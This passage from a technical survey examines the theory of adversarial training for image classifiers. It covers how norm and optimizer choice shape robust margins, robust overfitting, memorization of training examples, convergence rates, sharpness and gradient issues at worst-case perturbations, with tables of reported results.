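Both bounds also include the term with η. The factor 2/√n comes from the appendix, which contains the proof; the main text has 1/(2√n).

The number of coordinates that matter determines which bound is smaller. In the next table, a k-sparse vector has about k nonzero coordinates of size about 1, and a dense vector has d such coordinates. The entries omit constants and the common factor 1/√n.

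| Teacher | Inputs | ℓ₁ bound | ℓ₂ bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| k-sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

In the last row, the two bounds are close without an attack. With k = 4 and d = 512, the attack adds 4ε to the first bound and 45ε to the second. The ℓ₂ norm does better in the third row, so a small ℓ₁ norm is not always the better choice against ℓ∞ attacks.

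The choice of norm stops mattering when ε reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin that any linear classifier has on the training data. At that radius, every classifier that still separates the balls has a robust margin of zero in every norm. A mismatch should therefore do the most harm at intermediate radii.

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions in 512 dimensions with 64 to 1,024 training examples. They compared gradient descent with two methods that favour a small ℓ₁ norm: coordinate descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal network. With a dense teacher and dense inputs, all three generalized about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training, their generalization gaps (training accuracy minus test accuracy, both under attack) differed by more than 20 percentage points when training data were scarce, and gradient descent did worst. This difference is the most striking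 result, but the bounds do not explain it, because they predict roughly equal performance in this case.

When the teacher had about 4 nonzero coordinates, the ℓ₁ methods were already ahead in ordinary training, and their lead grew in adversarial training at a quarter of the largest feasible radius. With a dense teacher and very sparse inputs, gradient descent could remain better. With dense data and half the largest feasible radius, coordinate descent was more robust on new data but less accurate on clean data.

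### Changing the optimizer of a neural network

Nobody has a comparable formula for the worst-case output of nonlinear networks, so Tsilivis and colleagues measured the effect of changing the optimizer. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Sign descent is steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm of the parameters, so it should favour a different margin from the one gradient descent favours.

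The first experiments trained two-layer ReLU networks without biases, which are homogeneous, to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart using small random subsets of MNIST (100 images in the runs plotted in the appendix). Training used the exponential loss, small initial weights and ten steps of ℓ∞-PGD. Without an attack, the optimizer made little difference. At ε = 0.2, both optimizers reached 100 percent robust accuracy on the training set, but robust accuracy on the test set was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign descent, averaged over three random seeds.

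The result reversed for convolutional networks with biases, trained on all ten digits. Gradient descent generalized better for these networks, and its advantage grew with larger ε and smaller training sets.

The linear bound does not predict the first result either. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks, the dimension factor would be d for sign descent and √d for gradient descent. The experiments do show that two networks with the same perfect robust training accuracy can differ on new data, and that the choice of optimizer matters more when the attack is stronger.

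### Robust overfitting

With gradient descent, the two-layer networks also became less robust on test data late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After some point, the robust training loss keeps falling while the robust test error rises. Work from 2018 had already studied the gap between robust training and test performance, and Rice and colleagues showed that continued training widens it by worsening test performance.

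They measured the lowest robust test error during training and the average over the last five passes through the data, both against PGD.

| Dataset | Attack norm and radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
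| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest error came shortly after the first reduction in the step size. Smoother step-size schedules and networks of other sizes did not remove the effect. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a more elaborate method that had also relied on an early checkpoint. Of the other remedies Rice and colleagues tried, only extra unlabelled data improved on early stopping, and only at some checkpoints.

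Later measurements confirm the pattern. In the CIFAR-10 training curves in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), for ℓ∞ radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, robust overfitting is worse at the larger radii. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) again reports that robust test accuracy peaks after the first step-size reduction and then declines. It also presents BETA-AT, whose attack maximizes a different objective and whose last checkpoint performs about as well as its best. With early stopping, however, BETA-AT is only about as good as the standard methods.

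*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) examines which training images harm robustness on unseen data. For each of four architectures, it compares 60 networks from six training methods, each at its peak robust test accuracy. All 60 networks with MobileNet-V2, a small architecture, misclassified the same 8,979 training images. With the much larger WideResNet-34-10, all 60 misclassified the same 1,559. The networks were therefore most robust on new data while still violating the robust problem's constraints on many training examples. Satisfying the remaining constraints may be what reduces this robustness.

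Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting might come from an implicit bias that takes effect late in training. That is plausible for their homogeneous networks, whose test robustness depended on the optimizer, but they did not measure the margin during training.

### Memorizing the training balls

A classifier can satisfy the constraints without learning anything robust by treating the training balls as exceptions. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) starts with a classifier that is accurate on clean data but easy to attack, and overrides it inside each training ball with the correct label. The new classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the training set and stays accurate on clean test data, but it remains easy to attack near new examples.

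Li and Li prove that a ReLU network can approximate this classifier with a number of parameters polynomial in the input dimension d, plus about nd more, up to logarithmic factors. The result requires bounded inputs, two classes more than 2ε apart, and an original classifier that a network of polynomial size can represent. They also show that for some data distributions that meet these conditions, a network needs a number of parameters exponential in d to be robust on new examples. Memorizing can therefore take far fewer parameters than learning a robust classifier, at least in the worst case.

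To show that training can reach such a solution, Li and Li turn to inputs made of patches, with d coordinates per patch. One patch is αyu, where u is a fixed unit vector, y is the label and α is the strength of the signal. The other patches are random noise orthogonal to u. The network has two layers with fixed output weights and computes

f(X) = ½ Σᵣ Σⱼ (wᵣ·Xⱼ)^q,

where Xⱼ is patch j and q is odd. It is homogeneous of order q. During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along u, with a radius just below α.

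Suppose q = 3, α = 10 and ε = 9. The attack reduces the signal's strength to a tenth and its contribution to the output to a thousandth. Gradient descent learns the signal first, until the clean outputs are about 1. At that point the outputs on the attacked examples are still close to zero, so the loss on them remains high. Learning more of the signal would lower this loss only slowly. The attack doesn't affect the noise patches, so the network memorizes each training example's noise instead.

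Li and Li prove that after polynomially many steps, the clean test error and the robust training error are both close to zero, but the robust test error is at least about 1/2. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network had 100 percent robust accuracy on the training set, but on the test set it had 98.5 percent clean accuracy and only 17.5 percent robust accuracy. However, the simulation used ε = α, which lets an attacker erase the signal completely, so no classifier could have exceeded 50 percent robust accuracy on the test set. In the theorem, ε is slightly smaller than α, and a robust classifier exists.

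The proof tracks the signal and noise parts of the weights during training and does not use KKT points. But in a simplified version of this setting, one can check directly that the KKT conditions permit pure memorization. (The calculation is not in the paper.) Let each input have one signal patch and one noise patch ξᵢ, with q = 3 and with orthogonal noise patches of norm s. Use one neuron per training example, with

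wᵢ = 2^(1/3) yᵢ ξᵢ/s².

Then wᵢ·ξᵢ = 2^(1/3) yᵢ, so the output on example i is yᵢ. The attack cannot change this output, because every neuron is orthogonal to u. The gradient of yᵢ f with respect to wᵢ is a positive multiple of yᵢξᵢ, and hence of wᵢ, while the other examples contribute nothing to this neuron's gradient. All the KKT conditions of the robust problem hold for this attack. But the network's output does not depend on the signal, so it classifies new data correctly only half the time, even without an attack.

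Maximizing the margin can still select this solution. Its squared norm is 2^(2/3) n/s², while a network that uses only the signal needs 2^(2/3)/(α − ε)². With s = 10, α = 10 and ε = 9, the memorizing network has the larger robust parameter margin for any training set of fewer than 100 examples. The squared norm needed for memorization grows with the number of examples, while that needed to use the signal stays the same.

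The comparison depends on n(α − ε)²/s², the number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio after the attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a condition of the same form for a different architecture. Its simulations used 2 to 22 training examples, and networks that overfitted the training data became more robust on test data only when the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio were both large enough.

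Lee and Chung extend Li and Li's patch model to include a few training examples whose signal the network cannot represent, so it can fit them only by memorizing their noise. They study a network that learns from a second network's predictions, and prove that if the second network's predictions on these examples are confident, they cause robust overfitting, while uncertain predictions prevent it.

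### Data on which adversarial training generalizes

A year earlier, the same two authors had proved a positive result for another kind of patch data in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024). In their data model, each class has a strong, robust feature that appears in few patches and a weak, non-robust feature that appears in many. The ℓ∞ attack can erase the weak feature or replace it with another class's weak feature, but it can barely reduce the strong one.

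Ordinary training learns mainly the weak, non-robust feature. Early in training, how fast each feature grows depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over the patches. In one simulation, there is one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. An attack with radius 1.2 reduces these sums to about 0.5 and 0.

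The attack takes one step proportional to the input gradient and then clips the result. This gradient is small while the weights are small, so the network first learns the weak feature, as in ordinary training. Once the network has learned that feature strongly enough for the attack to erase it, only the robust feature keeps growing. Li and Li prove that after polynomially many steps, the network correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training example and has robust test error close to zero. In the simulation, robust test accuracy stayed at zero until about iteration 150 and then began to rise.

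The result depends on a feature that generalizes to new examples and survives the attack. In the 2025 model, the attack removes nearly all of the only feature that generalizes. The 2024 proof also tracks how features grow. The KKT theorem would not apply to its network anyway, because the activation function is cubic near zero and linear further out, which makes the network non-homogeneous.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) studies a homogeneous two-layer network with fixed output weights and the leaky ReLU activation max(az, z), where the slope a is between 0 and 1. Its guarantee holds for any width and any bounded starting weights, but requires that a linear classifier separate the whole distribution with a Euclidean margin γ larger than ε. Each training step uses a fresh example, so the guarantee applies directly to the distribution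 and needs no bound on the complexity of the function class. The attack is PGD on a modified loss, and Mianjy and Arora prove that it comes close to the worst perturbation whenever a sufficiently damaging one exists.

The number of training examples in their bound grows roughly like 1/(γ − ε)². An attack radius of half the margin therefore requires about four times as many examples as ordinary training, and a radius of 90 percent of the margin requires about 100 times as many. The proof adapts the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classification, and again does not use KKT points.

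The guarantee covers all successful attacks only when a = 1, where the network is a linear classifier. The theorem scales the hidden weights to norm 1 and counts an attack as successful only if it pushes the signed output below −β, where β is at least 2(1 − a)ε‖v‖ and v is the vector of output weights. But an attack of radius ε can change the scaled network's output by at most ε‖v‖. If a is 1/2 or less, no attack on a correctly classified example can push the output below −β, so the bound counts only examples that the network already gets wrong without an attack. Mianjy and Arora note that shrinking the output weights can make β as small as desired, but this also shrinks the outputs in the same proportion.

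## How closely does practical adversarial training follow the theorems?

The theorems apply to gradient flow on a homogeneous network with an exact attack, run for infinite time from a point where the robust loss is already small. Practical training differs in several ways, some of which matter much more than others. People take finite steps, approximate the attack, use optimizers such as Adam, add skip connections and stop after a limited number of passes through the data.

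### How long convergence takes

Ordinary gradient flow on the two-neuron network [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊, with training points −1 and 1, moves the decision boundary to the best position, 0. For gradient descent, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the distance to this position shrinks only like 1/ln t. Once each neuron is active on just one training point, the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

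From then on, w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ stay constant, as they do under gradient flow. Once the outputs on the two examples are equal, the numerator is half the sum of these constants, so further training cannot remove this offset. The boundary approaches 0 only because the denominator grows like ln t.

From the earlier starting point (2, 0, −1, 0), the numerator tends to 0.5, and the boundary is at 0.033 at time 1,000,000. That distance does not halve until about time 4.5 × 10¹².

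The theorem holds for any fixed step size up to 0.5 and almost every starting point with an averaged loss below 0.5. The proof has to track b₂ − b₁ directly, because the biases of a nonlinear network could in principle shift the boundary quickly even if the weights grow slowly.

A second theorem gives a bound at finite times. He initialization, a standard scheme, draws random weights and sets the biases to zero, which puts the boundary at 0 before training begins. Training then moves it away. If w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3, w₂ starts between −0.5 and 0, and the step size η is at most 0.3, then for all t ≥ 7/η

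x* ≥ 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)).

After a million steps with η = 0.3, this bound is still about 0.01. Smorodinsky and colleagues point out that He initialization satisfies these conditions with constant probability, but that probability is only about 0.15 percent. Their simulations are more informative about typical runs.

In 10,000 runs of gradient descent from He initialization with η = 0.05, the network learned to classify both points 2,368 times. In all of these successful runs, the offset settled near its limit, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10 percent of them, the limit was at least 1. For those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum requires w₁ − w₂ to reach at least 100, which takes at least 10⁴⁰ steps.

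These results concern ordinary training. This network behaves differently under an exact attack, according to the following calculation, which is not in the paper. With ε = 0.5, the worst perturbed points are −0.5 and 0.5. As described earlier, each neuron's kink settles at the worst point of the opposite class, so b₁ = w₁/2 and b₂ = −w₂/2, and no constant offset remains. On the averaged loss, w₁ then grows at the rate 0.4e^(−w₁), and −w₂ follows the same equation. The difference between w₁ and −w₂ therefore shrinks like 1/t, and the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks like 1/(t ln t). Both columns below start from (2, 0, −1, 0).

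| Time | Distance from the best boundary, ordinary training | Distance, exact attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.0066 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.033 | 0.0000002 |

This speed depends on the radius and the data. With ε = 0.1, the first neuron's kink reaches its final position only at about time 190 million. Adversarial training also converges slowly on Feng and Paudice's two-example linear dataset.

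One faster method for linear classifiers is normalized gradient descent, which adjusts the step size according to the training loss and approaches the maximum margin at rate 1/t in ordinary training. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that the large steps these methods take can overshoot in a ReLU network and permanently deactivate neurons, and that the methods may not favour the same solutions as gradient descent.

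### Step size and sharpness

Gradient flow approximates gradient descent well when the gradient changes little over one step. The sharpness of the loss, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters, measures how fast the gradient can change. Near a minimum with curvature s, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last.

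In 2021 Cohen and colleagues observed that in ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness often rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. They called this the edge of stability. Feng and Paudice repeated these experiments with adversarial training on four architectures:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers (854,000 parameters);
- a convolutional network (544,000);
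- a residual network with nine blocks (293,000);
- a small vision transformer (661,000).

Feng and Paudice trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, using the mean squared error as the loss. The attacks had ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255 or Euclidean radii of 28/255, 70/255 and 112/255, all smaller than the usual benchmark radii. They generated the attacks with a single gradient step in one set of runs and with PGD in another.

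Under adversarial training, sharpness first rose, as in ordinary training, but then oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below 2/η. In ordinary training, sharpness hovered near this threshold in every case except the fully connected network at the smallest step size, η = 0.005, where the threshold is 400. Adversarial training showed the same rise and decline on 600 and 800 images and on the SVHN house-number images. Feng and Paudice also trained the convolutional network with small random perturbations instead of attacks. Its sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so the decline does not come simply from changing the data at every step.

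They explain it with a two-parameter model whose output is b(a + z), where the input z and the target are both 0. Without an attack, every point with a = 0 or b = 0 has zero loss. Gradient descent from their chosen starting points ends near a = 0, with sharpness b² just below 2/η. An attacker who can move z by up to c can make the output as large as (|a| + c)|b|, so only points with b = 0 have zero loss. The sharpness there is (|a| + c)². Training also reduces |a| to at most a constant times √η, so the final sharpness is of order η + c². For η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, η + c² is 0.02, while the threshold 2/η is 200.

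Low sharpness suggests that gradient flow might approximate adversarial training better than it approximates ordinary training, but the evidence is limited. The experiments measured curvature with the adversarial examples held fixed, which leaves out the kinks in the loss where the worst perturbation switches. For example, in an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of a coordinate changes sign when that coordinate's weight crosses zero. Gradient descent can keep stepping back and forth across this point even when the curvature on either side is close to zero. The experiments also used mean squared error, which a network can minimize at finite parameters, whereas the margin theorems require parameters that grow without bound.

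### Gradients at a worst-case perturbation

Madry and colleagues (2018) justified PGD training with a corollary of Danskin's theorem, according to which, if an attack finds a worst perturbation exactly, the gradient there gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows by counterexample that a step in this direction can raise the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

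A linear classifier can show how this fails. (This example is separate from the one in the paper.) Let w = (1, 0), with one example x = (1, 0) labeled +1 and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.8. The worst perturbation lowers the first coordinate to 0.2. Since w₂ = 0, the second coordinate does not affect the output, so the attack can set it to any value between −0.8 and 0.8 and do equally well. Suppose the attack returns (0.2, 0.8).

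Training on that example moves w to (1 + 0.2s, 0.8s) for some s > 0. The output on (0.2, 0.8) rises, but the attacker can now switch to (0.2, −0.8), where the output is

0.2(1 + 0.2s) − 0.8 · 0.8s = 0.2 − 0.6s.

The worst-case output was 0.2 before the step, so the robust loss has increased, however small s is. PGD from a random start has the same problem because the gradient in the second coordinate is zero, so that coordinate stays at its starting value. If this value is more than 0.05 from zero, as it is for 94 percent of uniformly random starts, the training step raises the robust loss.

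Danskin's theorem remains correct. Under the theorem, the robust loss changes in any direction at the largest of the rates for the individual worst perturbations, so a descent direction must lower the loss on all of them. In the example, the direction (0.2, 0) does this. It is the average of the two extreme adversarial examples and the shortest vector in the Clarke subdifferential of the worst-case output.

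Gradient flow with an exact attack follows this direction. If w₂ became positive, the worst example would be (0.2, −0.8), which would push w₂ back down, and a negative w₂ would likewise be pushed back up. The flow therefore stays at w₂ = 0, and the robust loss falls. The chain rule in the convergence proof also requires every element of the subdifferential to give the same rate of change along the path. This excludes (0.2, 0.8) as a velocity, except at isolated instants, because the two extreme examples would give rates of 0.68 and −0.6.

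Gradient descent with small steps alternates between the two sides. One step raises the robust loss, the next moves w₂ back to about 0, and together they increase the worst-case output by about 0.08s. With many coordinates and larger steps, the updates can fail to average out this way. For any number of steps chosen in advance, Feng and Paudice construct linearly separable datasets on which, whatever the step size, the robust loss rises infinitely often and is still above a positive constant after that many steps.

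Exact ties are rare at randomly chosen parameters, but the examples in earlier sections show that training can move toward them. Latorre and colleagues propose a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction, based on the correct reading of the theorem. But they report that PGD training still performs better for ReLU networks with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of each batch. Current theory does not explain PGD's advantage in these networks.

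### Other optimizers

Steepest descent in a given norm takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of a fixed length in that norm. Gradient descent is steepest descent in the Euclidean norm. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proves that the choice of norm determines which margin ordinary training increases.

Their theorem covers steepest descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, under the same assumptions as Lyu and Li's, including that the summed exponential loss S falls below 1 at some time. Every limit direction of θ is then the direction of a KKT point of the standard problem, except that the norm that defines the algorithm replaces the Euclidean norm in the objective.

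Lyu and Li's proof splits the velocity into radial and tangential parts, which only works in Euclidean geometry. *Flavors of Margin* uses the speed v, measured in the algorithm's own norm. The loss falls at rate v² and ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most v, so the smoothed margin γ̃ satisfies

d/dt log γ̃ ≥ v²/(S log(1/S)) − L v/‖θ‖.

Euler's identity gives L S log(1/S) ≤ ‖θ‖v, so the right side is never negative.

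*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends the result to optimizers with momentum, which average recent gradients. Muon makes all the singular values of this average equal, then uses it to update the weight matrix. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, so its updates resemble those of sign descent.

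| Optimizer | Norm of θ in the margin | Main conditions of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Euclidean | Small loss at some time; ReLU allowed |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute value of any parameter | The same |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute values | The same |
| Adam | Largest absolute value of any parameter | Smooth network, decaying learning rate, assumed convergence in direction |
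| Muon | Largest singular value in any weight matrix | The same as Adam |

For a network of order L, the learning rate for Adam and Muon must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. The theorems also assume the limiting direction has a positive margin. They cover ReLU networks only if the gradients, suitably rescaled, converge during training, and this condition appeared to fail in the paper's MNIST experiments. Even so, after training on 2,048 digits to a loss of 10⁻⁸, the methods reached the largest margins in the norms the theory predicts, for both ReLU and squared ReLU.

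The theorem for Adam also omits the small constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Late in training, the gradients become so small that this constant dominates, and Adam behaves like gradient descent. On two MNIST digits, *Flavors of Margin* found that Adam with default settings first increased the margin associated with sign descent and later switched to increasing the Euclidean margin. The switch required a loss below 10⁻⁷, so most training runs would end before it. The theorem without the constant is therefore a better guide to a typical run than one about the limit with the constant included.

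Another common variant, AdamW, shrinks the parameters at every step. In 2024, Xie and Li showed that for smooth models, its limit points are KKT points of the loss subject to a bound on the largest parameter. Since the parameters stay bounded, margin theorems that require the parameter norm to grow without limit do not apply.

These theorems all concern ordinary training. For adversarial training of linear models, *The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues for steepest descent in the dual of the attack norm, which is coordinate descent when the attack is ℓ∞. Feng and Paudice cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that other optimizers maximize the robust margin at faster rates, but the analysis does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks.

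For deep homogeneous networks, the steepest-descent theorem extends to training with an exact attack. *Flavors of Margin* does not state this result, but it follows from the theorem by the same substitution as in the Euclidean case. The worst-case outputs have the properties that the proof requires, so they can replace the ordinary outputs throughout. If the summed robust loss falls below 1, every limit direction is the direction of a KKT point of the robust problem in the algorithm's norm.

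The same substitution does not work for Adam and Muon, because a worst-case output generally has kinks even when the network is smooth. One would have to prove that the gradients stabilize as training continues, and they may never do so if training keeps switching between two equally bad perturbations.

It is also unclear how much the late-stage margin matters for accuracy on new data. In one set of experiments in *Flavors of Margin*, a larger network learned from data labelled by a smaller one. Coordinate descent often generalized better than gradient descent when used from the start, but switching to it after the network had reached perfect training accuracy helped only slightly. The early part of training, which the margin theorems do not describe, seemed to matter more.

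### Networks that are not homogeneous

Skip connections break homogeneity, but only through terms that grow more slowly than the rest of the output. Consider a network with one residual block,

f(θ; x) = u·(x + Vσ(Wx)),

where u is a vector of output weights. The term u·x has order 1 in the parameters, and u·Vσ(Wx) has order 3. Euler's identity therefore becomes

θ·h = 3f(θ; x) − 2u·x,

with an error that grows only linearly in ‖θ‖. Cai and colleagues call a network near-M-homogeneous if polynomials of suitable degree bound this kind of error, the output and the gradients on the training examples. This network is near-3-homogeneous.

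To control the error, they subtract a correction p(‖θ‖) in the numerator of the smoothed margin:

(log(1/S) − p(‖θ‖))/‖θ‖^M.

The summed loss S must also start below a stricter threshold, e^(−p(‖θ‖)). For the residual network, the formula gives p(‖θ‖) = B‖θ‖, where B is the largest norm of any training input. If B = 1 and ‖θ‖ = 10, S must start below about 0.000045 instead of 1.

For this network, the stricter threshold makes every signed output larger than B‖θ‖, and the skip term u·x can contribute at most B‖θ‖. The network would therefore still classify every training example correctly without its skip connection.

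Once the loss is below the threshold, the corrected margin increases, the norm of θ goes to infinity and the direction of θ converges. Cai and colleagues prove that the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for a homogeneous network that keeps only the highest-order part of f. In the example, this part is u·Vσ(Wx), so the skip connection disappears from the limiting problem. For a two-layer network with residual connections, they also prove that gradient flow reaches the threshold from zero initialization. They extend the convergence results to gradient descent, allowing large step sizes under additional technical conditions.

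The limiting network can describe a real one poorly for a very long time. The norm ‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/M), and in the example the skip term's share of the output shrinks like 1/‖θ‖². The share at time 10⁶ therefore doesn't halve until roughly time 10¹⁷.

Making the result robust would take three changes, though this is a derivation and not a published theorem. First, the bounds on the error, output and gradients must hold throughout every training ball, not only at the training examples. In the residual network, this raises B by ε under a Euclidean attack. When several worst perturbations tie, they all give the same output, so averaging their gradients preserves the bound on the error in Euler's identity. Second, the attack must be exact. Third, the robust loss must fall below the stricter threshold.

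The arguments for margin growth and convergence in direction still hold with these changes. Obtaining the KKT conditions would also require checking that the rescaled gradients at the worst perturbations approach those of the limiting homogeneous network.

Rescaling the weights that feed into a batch-normalized layer barely changes the layer's output, so increasing those weights does not increase the outputs as the proof requires.

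### Does the robust loss become small enough?

For the logistic loss on a homogeneous network, the convergence theorem applies once the robust loss, summed over all training examples, falls below log 2, or about 0.69. With 50,000 examples, the average loss must be below 0.000014. A single example that an attacker can make the network misclassify contributes at least log 2, so the theorem can't apply while any such example remains.

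Large robust networks can be far from this threshold. Lee and Chung compared networks at their peak robust test accuracy. Every WideResNet misclassified the same 1,559 training images, and these alone put each network's summed robust loss at more than 1,000 times the threshold. The PGD-trained network in the *MMA Training* experiment had not reached the threshold either, since many of its training images had margins far below ε.

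Small networks can come much closer. The two-layer networks that Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues trained on subsets of MNIST reached 100 percent robust accuracy on their training data. But the researchers measured this with PGD, which can miss the worst perturbation, and even perfect robust accuracy does not guarantee a small summed loss.

Longer training may bring a large network closer to the threshold, but robust overfitting gives practitioners a reason to stop early.
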